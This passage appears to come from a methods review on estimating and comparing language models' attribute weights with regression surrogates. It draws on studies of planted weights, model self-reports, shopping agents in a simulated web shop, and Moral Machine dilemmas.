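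A simulation without any planted difference can also show how much of a real disagreement between models is estimation error. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness, and then estimated each judge's weights on the attributes. The weights correlated .609 on average across pairs of the 19 judges. When they simulated 19 judges with identical weights and refitted the regressions, the average correlation was .944, so estimation error accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

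### Language models with planted weights

Real language models don't follow a regression equation exactly, so planting weights in one is a harder test. Plunkett and colleagues did this with their 100 invented characters, training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. They also asked the models about their weights. In separate conversations that contained no choices, each model considered ten further decisions per character and reported only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlations:

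| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with estimated weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reports from the original, untrained model with the same estimated weights | .10 | −.01 |

The correlations in the first row reflect two kinds of error. The models may not have learned the target weights exactly, and the regression may not have estimated the learned weights exactly. Plunkett and colleagues could have separated the two by simulating choosers that follow the targets perfectly and fitting the same regression to 50 choices from each.

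Both models learned from the same examples, so a comparison should ideally find no difference between them. But if their errors are independent, the two sets of estimated weights would correlate at only about .73 (.84 × .87). A researcher who found that correlation between two ordinary models might easily conclude that they have different priorities.

Regression error can't explain why the reports correlated only about .5 with the estimated weights. If GPT-4o had learned the target weights perfectly, regression error would be the only reason the estimates correlated .84 with the targets rather than 1. A perfectly accurate report would then also have correlated .84 with the estimates, not .54. If GPT-4o learned the weights imperfectly, the regression was more accurate than .84 suggests, and a perfect report would have correlated even more strongly with the estimates.

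The target weights were random, so a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and guessing what people usually want would not explain the reports' accuracy. The original models' reports were also almost unrelated to the planted weights. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the target weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The improvement suggests the models had information about their weights that their first reports did not express.

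The same training improved reports about 100 new characters with no planted weights, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what a character would want could shape both the choices and the reports.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) reports a blinded test with planted flaws. The audited models were regressions, tree-based models and small neural networks, not language models, and they predicted death or dependency after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, did the auditing. It could submit invented patients but saw only the models' predictions.

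Liu and Yang trained eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor examined each of the 32 models three times and had to return a surrogate and a separate list of problems each time.

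The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A script found all 24 flaws, but it was written for this purpose by people who knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

The 69 successes come from the lists of problems, not from the surrogates' coefficients, so they don't show how often a person reading a surrogate would have noticed the flaw. The surrogates were faithful, with an average R² of 0.976, but they had a median of 128 terms. An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms reached 0.959.

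The auditor was much less reliable when there was nothing to find. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, with an average of 17 per run. Across all the models, 60% of the 1,089 checkable problems failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these were real but small steps in the predictions, while 15% of all checkable problems were not in the model at all. A comparison of two language models with over a hundred coefficients each would probably produce a similar list of minor differences.

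A flawed copy and its clean original also differ in exactly one known way. Liu and Yang audited the two models separately, but fitting a surrogate to each and subtracting one from the other would directly test whether a comparison detects that difference and no others.

### Swapping surrogates

Two models' weights can differ without affecting their choices much. To measure how much the difference matters, a researcher can use model A's surrogate to predict model B's choices on new cases. If A's surrogate predicts them as well as B's own does, the claimed difference in weights does not help predict B's choices in those cases.

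With two options, the accuracy lost by swapping is

loss = q × (2r − 1)

Here q is the share of cases on which the two surrogates predict different choices, and r is how often B's own surrogate is right on those cases. The swap changes nothing on the other cases, because the surrogates make the same prediction. If they disagree on 10% of cases and B's own surrogate is right on 70% of these, the swap lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points.

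When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's 87 weights with those of one judge, Qwen3.5 27B, average accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Their simulation had shown that the judges' weights differ by much more than estimation error, but the different weights evidently lead to the same verdict on most pairs of responses. This can easily happen when attributes are correlated, as clarity and readability presumably are.

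The result of a swap also depends on the measure. Toy model A's surrogate always favours the same product as toy model B's, so it predicts B's choices as accurately as B's own surrogate does. Its log-likelihood is worse because it gives the better but more expensive product a probability of 73%, while B picks it 62% of the time. To test for different trade-offs, the researcher should use accuracy or rescale A's weights to fit B's noise before calculating the log-likelihood.

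### New cases on which the surrogates disagree

A swap can cost little because the difference is unimportant or because the cases rarely test it. Toy models A and C have opposite priorities, but both usually pick a product that is better and cheaper than the alternative. A researcher can look for more informative cases as follows:

1. Generate many possible cases within the range of the original ones.
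2. Calculate both surrogates' predictions and keep the cases where they clearly favour different options.
3. Record the predictions, then show the cases to both models.
4. Count how often each model picks the option that its own surrogate favours.

For a product that is one step better and one step more expensive, A's surrogate predicts a 73% chance of a purchase and C's predicts 27%. Twenty pairs like this would usually be enough, since the expected gap of 46 points is more than three times its standard error of about 14 points. If only one random pair in ten had this structure, the researcher would need about 200 random pairs to get 20 such pairs.

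This test only requires counting choices, with no new regression. Wilson and Collins recommend designing experiments so that simple statistics like this show the effect, and note that modelling is rarely informative when such statistics don't show it. If two models choose alike on cases selected to separate them, the difference in their weights was probably an artefact of the surrogates. If each model chooses as its own surrogate predicts, the difference is real for cases of this kind, although such cases may be rare in practice.

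Researchers should select cases using the surrogates' predictions, not the models' answers. For part of their analysis, Cao and colleagues kept only pairs of responses on which at least a third of the judges had disagreed with the majority. Agreement between judges was 49.8% on these pairs, against 74.0% on the full set, and they point out that the lower figure results from the selection. Some of the disagreement in such a set is noise, and selecting cases this way from two runs of the same model would make it seem to disagree with itself. Researchers who select cases from observed disagreements should collect fresh answers to them before drawing conclusions.

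### Stated reasons and altered cases

Freedman and Toni tested whether the attribute a model calls decisive is the one its surrogate identifies. Each option had four attributes, each low, medium or high. For example, drugs varied in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and public policies and software had similar sets. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B had to choose an option and name the most important attribute, each in two settings that differed in the amount of reasoning.

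For each model, setting and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 pairs of options and tested it on 100 new pairs. They showed every pair in four versions, varying the order of the options and attributes, and collected three answers to each version.

The surrogate's decisive attribute is the one that contributes most to the option the surrogate predicts. Suppose the weights on efficacy and safety are 1.5 and 1, and one drug is one step better than the other in efficacy and two steps better in safety. Efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2, so safety is decisive for this pair even though efficacy has the larger weight.

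The surrogates predicted 80.4% of choices on the new pairs. A rule that weights all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and a rule that counts each option's advantages predicted 63.4%. The models named the surrogate's decisive attribute only 61.0% of the time. When they scored how decisive each attribute was in a new conversation, the figure was 61.3%.

In two control versions of the drug task, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these irrelevant attributes as decisive in 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and the attributes were decisive according to the surrogates in 1.1% to 1.6%. This is a useful check on the regressions because irrelevant attributes should have no influence.

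Freedman and Toni also altered the cases, either removing one attribute or setting it to medium for both options. A surrogate predicts how such a change should affect the choices. Take the product that is one step better and one step more expensive, and equalise one attribute at a time:

| Toy model | Original pair | Quality equalised | Cheapness equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% | 88% |
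| C | 27% | 12% | 73% |

Equalising quality should therefore move A's choices by 46 percentage points and C's by only 15. Equalising an attribute is a cleaner test than removing it, because a model might treat missing safety information, for example, as a bad sign.

In all three settings tested with four attributes, changing the attribute with the largest weight altered the most choices. For example, equalising effectiveness changed 46.0% of Qwen3's choices between policies, and equalising reliability changed 38.0% of Ministral's choices between software. For Ministral, the full order of the effects matched the order of the weights. This is limited evidence, since four attributes would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. Comparing the size of each change with the surrogate's prediction would be a stronger test.

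### Poor self-reports or a faulty surrogate

The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% could mean that the models describe their decisions poorly or that the surrogates identify the wrong attribute. It also partly reflects how Freedman and Toni defined the decisive attribute, which they looked for among the advantages of the option the surrogate predicted. A model that chose the other option would sensibly name an advantage of that option, which couldn't match. If models always name an advantage of the option they choose, agreement can't exceed 80.4%, and 61.0% is about 76% of that maximum.

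Some of the agreement is also automatic. If the attribute levels are equally likely, each option has exactly one advantage in about a quarter of the pairs, and naming the chosen option's advantage guarantees a match. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the surrogate about 70% of the time when the surrogate predicted its choice correctly. The 76% is not much higher, so it is weak evidence that the models can identify what decided their choices.

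In a separate six-attribute task about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, Freedman and Toni identified the decisive attribute from the option the model actually chose. Mispredicted choices therefore no longer lowered the agreement, but it was still only 64.4% for GPT-5 mini and 56.0% for Qwen3. Naming an attribute at random would match between 41% and 59% of the time in this task, depending on how often a model chooses the option with more advantages.

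The altered cases provide better evidence about which explanation is right. In 314 cases, the attribute the model named differed from the one the surrogate identified for the model's actual choice. Freedman and Toni changed each of the two attributes and recorded how often the choice changed:

| Change to the case | Surrogate's attribute | Attribute named by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
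| Equalised | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the two disagreed, the surrogate's attribute usually had more influence. Across the whole study, two answers to the same pair differed about 27% of the time when only the order or the sample varied, so some of the changes in both columns are noise. The named attribute may therefore have had little influence in many of these cases.

The form of the regression doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Freedman and Toni tried one surrogate with separate weights for one-step and two-step differences, and another that estimated a probability for each combination of differences. On the three main topics, these identified the same decisive attribute as the original surrogate in 96% and 93% of cases respectively, and predicted choices almost equally well. Neither would detect a model that switches between several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest some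 models do. For such a model, a stated reason could be accurate for one answer even though the surrogate, which averages over all answers, identifies a different attribute as decisive.

Research on people shows how a faulty surrogate can make self-reports look worse than they are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then report their weights. A graded weighted sum of all the attributes best described only 40% of participants. The others used shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the weighted sum, which probably distorted their conclusions about self-knowledge.

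When Morris and colleagues fitted each person's own decision rule, the weights people reported correlated with the estimated weights at .80 and .86 on average in two studies of homes, and at .57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were not just inferring their weights from their choices. A similar control for language models would be to show one model's choices to another and ask it to estimate the first model's weights.

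Self-reports are a poor basis for comparing language models because their accuracy varies widely. In Freedman and Toni's study, their agreement with the surrogate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5 nano with less reasoning on software to 85.2% for GPT-5 mini with more reasoning on policies. If two models name different attributes as most important, they may have different priorities, or one may describe its choices less accurately. Testing both models on cases where the options are equal on those attributes would help to tell which explanation is right.

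## Differences found in buying decisions

Many of the earlier examples come from a shopping study run in a simulated web shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Allouah and colleagues filled the shop with real Amazon listings, eight in each of eight categories ranging from toilet paper to washing machines, and displayed each category as two rows of four. The model received a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. It explained its reasoning and then added one product to the cart, without opening any product pages.

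In each of the 500 versions of a category's page, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products and

- multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between 0.56 and 1.8
- moved each rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product ended up between 4.1 and 4.9
- multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor, usually between 0.14 and 7
- put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four listings, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others and an "Only X remaining" tag on another

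The table shows the weights from the three conditional logit models. The top-row weight is relative to the bottom row, and the column weights to the fourth column.

| Attribute | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
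| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Only X remaining" tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Price (log) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Number of reviews (log) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

Most effects have the same direction in all three models. All three prefer products that are cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed. They also favour the top row and products labelled "Overall Pick", and penalise those labelled "Sponsored". They differ in how strong these effects are and in which columns they favour.

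### What a better rating is worth

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a larger weight on the rating than Claude Sonnet 4, but its weight on price is larger too. As in the hotel study, expressing both in terms of price removes the effect of choice noise. Multiplying a product's price by λ changes its value by the price weight times ln λ, so the price rise that exactly cancels an extra 0.1 stars is

exp(0.1 × rating weight / |price weight|) − 1

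For the three models this gives

- Gemini 2.5 Flash: exp(0.5388 / 2.190) − 1 ≈ 28%
- Claude Sonnet 4: exp(0.4913 / 1.623) − 1 ≈ 35%
- GPT-4.1: exp(0.8300 / 1.612) − 1 ≈ 67%

On this scale, a better rating is worth less to Gemini than to Claude, the reverse of what the raw weights suggest. The order of these two models is fragile, however. Applying the formula to the weights from the rerun seven weeks later gives 34% for Gemini and 32% for Claude. The table shows the price equivalents of four improvements in August and in the September rerun:

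| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | 35%, then 32% | 67%, then 64% | 28%, then 34% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19%, then 19% | 37%, then 39% | 17%, then 19% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92%, then 79% | 64%, then 64% | 138%, then 205% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113%, then 105% | 91%, then 97% | 17%, then 40% |

In both runs, GPT-4.1 gives ratings and reviews about twice as much weight relative to price as the other two models do, and Gemini gives the "Overall Pick" tag the most weight relative to price. Gemini's stronger response to the tag is even clearer when measured against ratings instead of price. In August, the tag had the same effect as a rating increase of 0.35 stars for Gemini, 0.22 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-4.1.

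The largest percentages are extrapolations. Only about one in 40 of the random price changes raised a price by more than 80%, so a figure of 138% or 205% is reliable only if the regression's logarithmic form holds well beyond most of the data.

The regression also can't show how the models respond to wording, because each product's constant includes the effect of its title. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category. A new title for a mousepad, which mentioned its size and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward, raised its market share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 did the shopping. The gain was 5.3 points with Claude and a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini. Across categories, the average gains were closer, at 5.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini, so any preference GPT-4.1 may have for titles it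 would write itself can't be large in general.

### Position effects

The August weights imply the following purchase probabilities for each position on a page of eight identical products. An even split would give each position 12.5%.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
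| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

No position is best for all three models. A seller who pays for the top left corner would get three times an even share of GPT-4.1's choices but slightly less than an even share of Claude's. Choice noise can't explain this difference, because it can't change which column a model chooses most often.

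To check whether the preferences came from the way the models read screenshots, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list of the products. Position still mattered. Being first instead of last multiplied the odds of a purchase by 7.5 with Claude and 2.9 with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the third position did best, doubling the odds, although this estimate is less precise because Gemini was tested on only 100 lists per category instead of 500.

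Switching from screenshots to text changed other weights too. A rating gain of 0.1 was worth about 46% in price for Claude, 62% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for Gemini, so GPT-4.1 still valued ratings most relative to price, but Claude was much closer to it than with screenshots. With text, the "Sponsored" tag had a weight of −1.815 for GPT-4.1 and −0.673 for Claude, a difference of about nine standard errors. With screenshots, the difference between these two models was too small to distinguish from chance.

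Telling the models to ignore position helped only a little. With screenshots, this instruction reduced the price equivalent of the top row from 105% to 80% for Claude, from 97% to 75% for GPT-4.1 and from 40% to 23% for Gemini. The instruction probably had a modest effect on Claude, although Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in its position effects. Their estimates for Claude's top row, 1.250 before and 1.039 after, differ by more than three standard errors.

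Adding one sentence saying that the user was price sensitive had a much larger effect. An extra 0.1 stars was then worth only 4% in price for Claude, 5% for GPT-4.1 and 2% for Gemini, and the "Overall Pick" tag had almost no effect on Claude or GPT-4.1. The added sentence changed the trade-off between rating and price far more than switching models did. The original experiment shows how the models differ when the user states no preference.

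### A change of version

Allouah and colleagues first tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google replaced with the official release while they were writing the paper. When they reran part of the experiment with the release, the weight on the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586. The effect changed direction, although it had been close to zero with the preview. The top row multiplied the odds of a purchase by 0.93 with the preview and by 1.80 with the release.

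Market shares also changed, although the products were the same. A different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The two versions differed about as much as models from different companies sometimes do. For example, Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each bought it about 25%.

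A comparison should report each model's exact version and the dates, because even the official release changed between August and September.

### Products that differ in only one way

Allouah and colleagues also showed the models pages with eight copies of the same product, one of which was slightly cheaper or better rated. They did this to test basic rationality, but the results also provide a check on the conditional logit. The table compares how often each model chose the better listing with the probability implied by its August weights, assuming the better listing is equally likely to appear in each position.

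| Model | 0.1 more stars: actual | 0.1 more stars: predicted | 1% cheaper: actual | 1% cheaper: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 18% | 99.5% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 23% | 91% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 19% | 99% | 13% |

The predictions are far too low. One reason could be that much of the choice noise on ordinary pages comes from differences between the products that the regression doesn't capture, such as how a brand's appeal depends on its price. Identical products have no such differences, so there would be less noise and every weight would be larger.

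But less noise can't be the whole explanation. Leaving position aside, GPT-4.1's weight on the rating would have to be about four times as large to account for its choices, and its weight on price about 260 times as large. When nothing else differs, the models seem to respond to which product is cheaper and hardly at all to how much cheaper it is. The price equivalents are averages for pages of clearly different products and would badly mislead a seller whose competitors offer the same item.

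The test also reverses one of the comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 has by far the largest weight on ratings, but it failed to choose the product with a 0.1-star advantage 15% of the time, while Gemini always chose it. A large weight on an attribute on ordinary pages evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will respond reliably to a small difference in it.

### Whether one cue dominates

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, argue that many shopping agents compare ratings first and use price only when the ratings are equal, rather than weighing attributes against each other. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model had two product pages open in a browser and had to add the better product to the cart. Cherep and colleagues combined each of 50 product pairs with ten persuasive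 messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and attached the message to the first product, the second or neither, which made 1,500 trials per model.

The researchers fitted a linear probability model, a type of least-squares regression, to the choices. Its inputs record whether a product was cheaper, better rated, viewed first or favoured by the message, but not how much cheaper or better rated it was. An effect of 20 points for the cheaper product means that the language model chose it 20 percentage points more often than the more expensive one (60% to 40%).

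In 14 of the 17 models, the better-rated product had an advantage of roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. Among thirty people who each made 50 choices on the same pairs, the advantage was only 5 points for the better-rated product and 9.4 points for the cheaper one, and neither was significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive to these cues than people are. The percentages alone can't establish this, because they also shrink as choices become noisier. People differ in their tastes in headphones and chocolate, and those differences act as noise in a regression that includes only the cues. Even if ratings influenced each person as strongly as they influence GPT-5, the group could still show a smaller average effect.

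The main evidence for a rating-first rule comes from a second set of pairs with equal ratings. In these pairs, o3's preference for the cheaper product was 83.3 points, compared with 15.2 in the ordinary pairs. But an ordinary weighted sum also predicts an increase, because price has more effect on a choice when a difference in ratings has not already made that choice nearly certain.

A rough calculation shows how large this increase should be. Let a be the weight on being better rated and b the weight on being cheaper in a logistic regression. If the cheaper product is better rated in half of the ordinary pairs, then

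effect of rating = σ(a + b) − σ(b − a)

effect of price = σ(a + b) + σ(b − a) − 1

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). For o3, effects of 77.6 and 15.2 points imply that a ≈ 2.37 and b ≈ 0.91. With equal ratings, the effect of price should then be 2σ(0.91) − 1, or 43 points.

The rating-first account makes a different prediction. Suppose o3 decides by rating alone in 77.6% of the ordinary pairs, by price alone in 15.2%, and at random in the rest. If it uses price in place of rating when the ratings are equal, the effect of price should rise to 77.6 + 15.2, or about 93 points. The table applies both calculations to seven of the models, with all figures in percentage points.

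| Model | Rating, ordinary pairs | Price, ordinary pairs | Price, equal ratings: weighted sum predicts | Price, equal ratings: rating-first predicts | Price, equal ratings: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 62 | 95 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 43 | 93 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 43 | 86 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 47 | 83 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 41 | 76 | 61.7 |
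| DeepSeek R1 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 41 | 85 | 33.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 44 | 79 | 20.4 |

The first four models are much closer to the rating-first rule, GPT-4.1 is in between, and DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 fall below both predictions. When the ratings were equal, Claude's preference for the product it viewed second grew from 9 to 38 points, so it seems to have used position instead of price to choose between them. The claim that one cue dominates therefore holds for some of the models but not for shopping agents in general.

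Part of the increase could also come from how Cherep and colleagues paired the products. For the ordinary pairs, they sorted each category by price and paired neighbours. To find pairs with equal ratings, they searched up to ten places away, which probably made the price gaps larger. In a further test, though, the size of the gap mattered little once one product was clearly cheaper, so larger gaps may not explain much of the increase. That result matches the choices between identical products in ACES, where a 1% discount was usually enough to decide the choice.

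Cherep and colleagues repeated their analysis with a logit, and the effects correlated at about 0.93 with the original ones, so the choice between a straight line and an S-shaped curve made little difference. This doesn't test whether the effects of the cues simply add together. A better test would edit the ratings in the same pairs of products and include an interaction between price and whether the ratings are equal. They did edit prices within the same pairs. When both ratings and prices were equal, the persuasive messages moved GPT-5's choices by 53.3 points, compared with 13.4 in the ordinary pairs, and no model still had a significant preference for the product that was originally cheaper.

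### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced all the models in these two studies. In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues apply ACES to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that the models still prefer cheaper, better-rated and more reviewed products, that "Sponsored" tags still reduce purchases and platform endorsements increase them, and that the effect of position still differs from model to model. The poster doesn't list the weights, so it supports the shared directions but not any particular difference in the size of the effects. GPT-4.1's unusually high weight on ratings and Gemini 2.5 Flash's strong response to "Overall Pick" should count as facts about those versions until someone measures them again. The hotel study, which included the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, also needed a common scale, so that need is not specific to those versions.

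Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure price equivalents without a regression. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, add a persuasive sentence to one of them, and raise that product's price in steps up to 26%. The price equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses that product half the time. Each product appears on each side equally often, and each gets the sentence equally often. The main data set covers 113,472 choices by seven models. Most of the models are older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, so the data set adds little about current versions.

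Six of the sentences or reworded facts won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Comparing two models by choice rates alone could miss a difference that large, because both rates would be close to 100%. Choice rates can also put effects in the wrong order. In one case, a listing stated that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, while the competing listing stated that one in ten return it. The "keep" wording won fewer choices at equal prices than a claim of scarcity did, but it was worth more in price.

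Even the largest of these values is well below the 64% to 138% that the August ACES weights imply for an "Overall Pick" tag. A platform's endorsement may be more persuasive than a seller's own sentence. The products also matter, since Buecheler and colleagues use closely matched pairs, and in ACES even a 1% price difference can decide most choices between identical products. Price equivalents from the two designs are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same model.

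The direct method can make a position effect look like indifference, because a model that always picks the first product chooses the one with the persuasive sentence exactly half the time. Buecheler and colleagues excluded the small Llama 3.1 8B from their comparisons between models because position largely determined its choices. They also advise against ranking models by price equivalents alone, since a high value may only reflect a weak response to price, so they measure each model's sensitivity to price separately, using pairs without a persuasive sentence.

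## Differences found in moral dilemmas, risky choices and judgements of text

Moral dilemmas have no price in which to express every weight, as shopping choices do, so most studies compare effects on choice probabilities directly. These effects shrink as choice noise grows.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment, published in 2018, that collected 40 million human decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one case, the car can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The cases vary nine attributes, and the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute measures how much it changes the chance of being spared. For example, an AMCE of 0.6 for species means that people spare the humans 80% of the time and the pets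 20%.

| Attribute | A positive AMCE means sparing | Human AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | 0.6 |
| Number | the larger group | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Age | the young | 0.5 |
| Law | those crossing legally | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Social status | those of higher status | 0.3 |
| Fitness | the physically fit | 0.2 |
| Gender | women | 0.1 |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 |
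| Intervention | those the car hits only if it swerves | close to zero |

When Takemoto put such dilemmas to four language models in 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human AMCEs and Google's PaLM 2 was furthest away. PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group. AMCEs can't show whether such a tendency reflects a preference or a misreading, but PaLM 2 may have misread the dilemmas. When asked for its reasons, it often answered that fewer people would die, when in fact more would.

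A year later, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models, with 5,000 to 50,000 cases each. Most models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, often more consistently than people do. The models differed most on the other attributes. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured passengers (AMCE −0.4), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians (0.5). One update of Gemini 1.5 Flash moved this AMCE from −0.7 to 0.7.

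The straight-line distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones, the same measure used in the 2023 study, ranged from 0.6 for one version of GPT-4 to about 2.0 for the small Gemma 2 models. The median was 0.9 for both proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters. Larger open models tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but newer ones were not reliably closer. The distance for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1.

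They also used principal component analysis, which compresses the nine AMCEs into a few dimensions, to map which models were alike. Two dimensions captured 74% of the variance. The GPT-4 family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were fairly close to the human point, while Claude 3 Opus and the early Gemini 1.5 Flash versions were far from it.

### Model size and distance from human answers

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The estimated relation between the distance D and the size S was

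D ∝ S^−0.10

so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human answers, and one a thousand times as large is about twice as close. Size explained half of the variance in the logarithm of the distance. The relation held after allowing for differences between model families, and the release date added nothing.

Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, and this difference was greatest among small models. The fitted equation implies that reasoning is associated with a distance from people about 30% shorter at 1 billion parameters, 20% shorter at 10 billion and 9% shorter at 100 billion.

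Although the trend is clear, its exact form is uncertain because a logarithmic curve fits almost as well as the power law (R² of 0.47 against 0.50) and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates from other publications.

### Direction and noise in the distance

A model's distance from people doesn't show, on its own, whether the model has no preferences or strong ones that differ from theirs. A model that tossed a coin in every case would have nine AMCEs of zero, and its distance from the human values in the table would be between 1.1 and 1.2. Claude 3 Opus has a distance of 1.2, although it has strong preferences, some of them the reverse of the human ones.

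Noise can also move a model closer to people or further from them. A model with exactly human priorities would be about 0.6 from people if its AMCEs were either half as large as theirs or 1.5 times as large. More noise would increase the distance in the first case and reduce it in the second.

The second situation is common because the human AMCEs average over people who disagree. Suppose four in five people would always save the humans and one in five would always save the pets. The human AMCE is then 0.6, although nobody is undecided. A model that always sides with the majority has an AMCE of 1.0, which differs from the human figure by 0.4. To match that figure, it would have to choose the pets a fifth of the time. The models may therefore only be more consistent than a group of people who disagree, which makes it hard to accept Takemoto's suggestion in the 2023 study that models lean towards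 more uncompromising decisions than people do.

To compare direction alone, a researcher can use the cosine of the angle between two sets of AMCEs, m and h:

cosine = (m₁h₁ + … + m₉h₉) / (√(m₁² + … + m₉²) × √(h₁² + … + h₉²))

It is 1 when one set is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The table gives rough values calculated from rounded AMCEs, using six attributes for GPT-4 and five for the group containing Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

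| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus group |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from people on these attributes | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Distance after multiplying the model's AMCEs by the best single factor | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Distance of a coin-tosser on the same attributes | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with the human AMCEs | 0.92 | 0.40 |

More than half of GPT-4's distance from people comes from the size of its average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Rescaling helps much less for the Claude group. Even with the best scaling factor, these models are hardly closer to people than random choice would be, so their priorities differ from people's.

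bin Ahmad and Takemoto notice that GPT-4 mostly agrees with people in direction and exceeds them in strength, but their distances and their map both use the raw AMCEs. In the study of model size, Takemoto raises a related question. Large models differ less from one another in their distance from people, which could mean that they converge on shared values or just that they become more consistent. He leaves this to future work.

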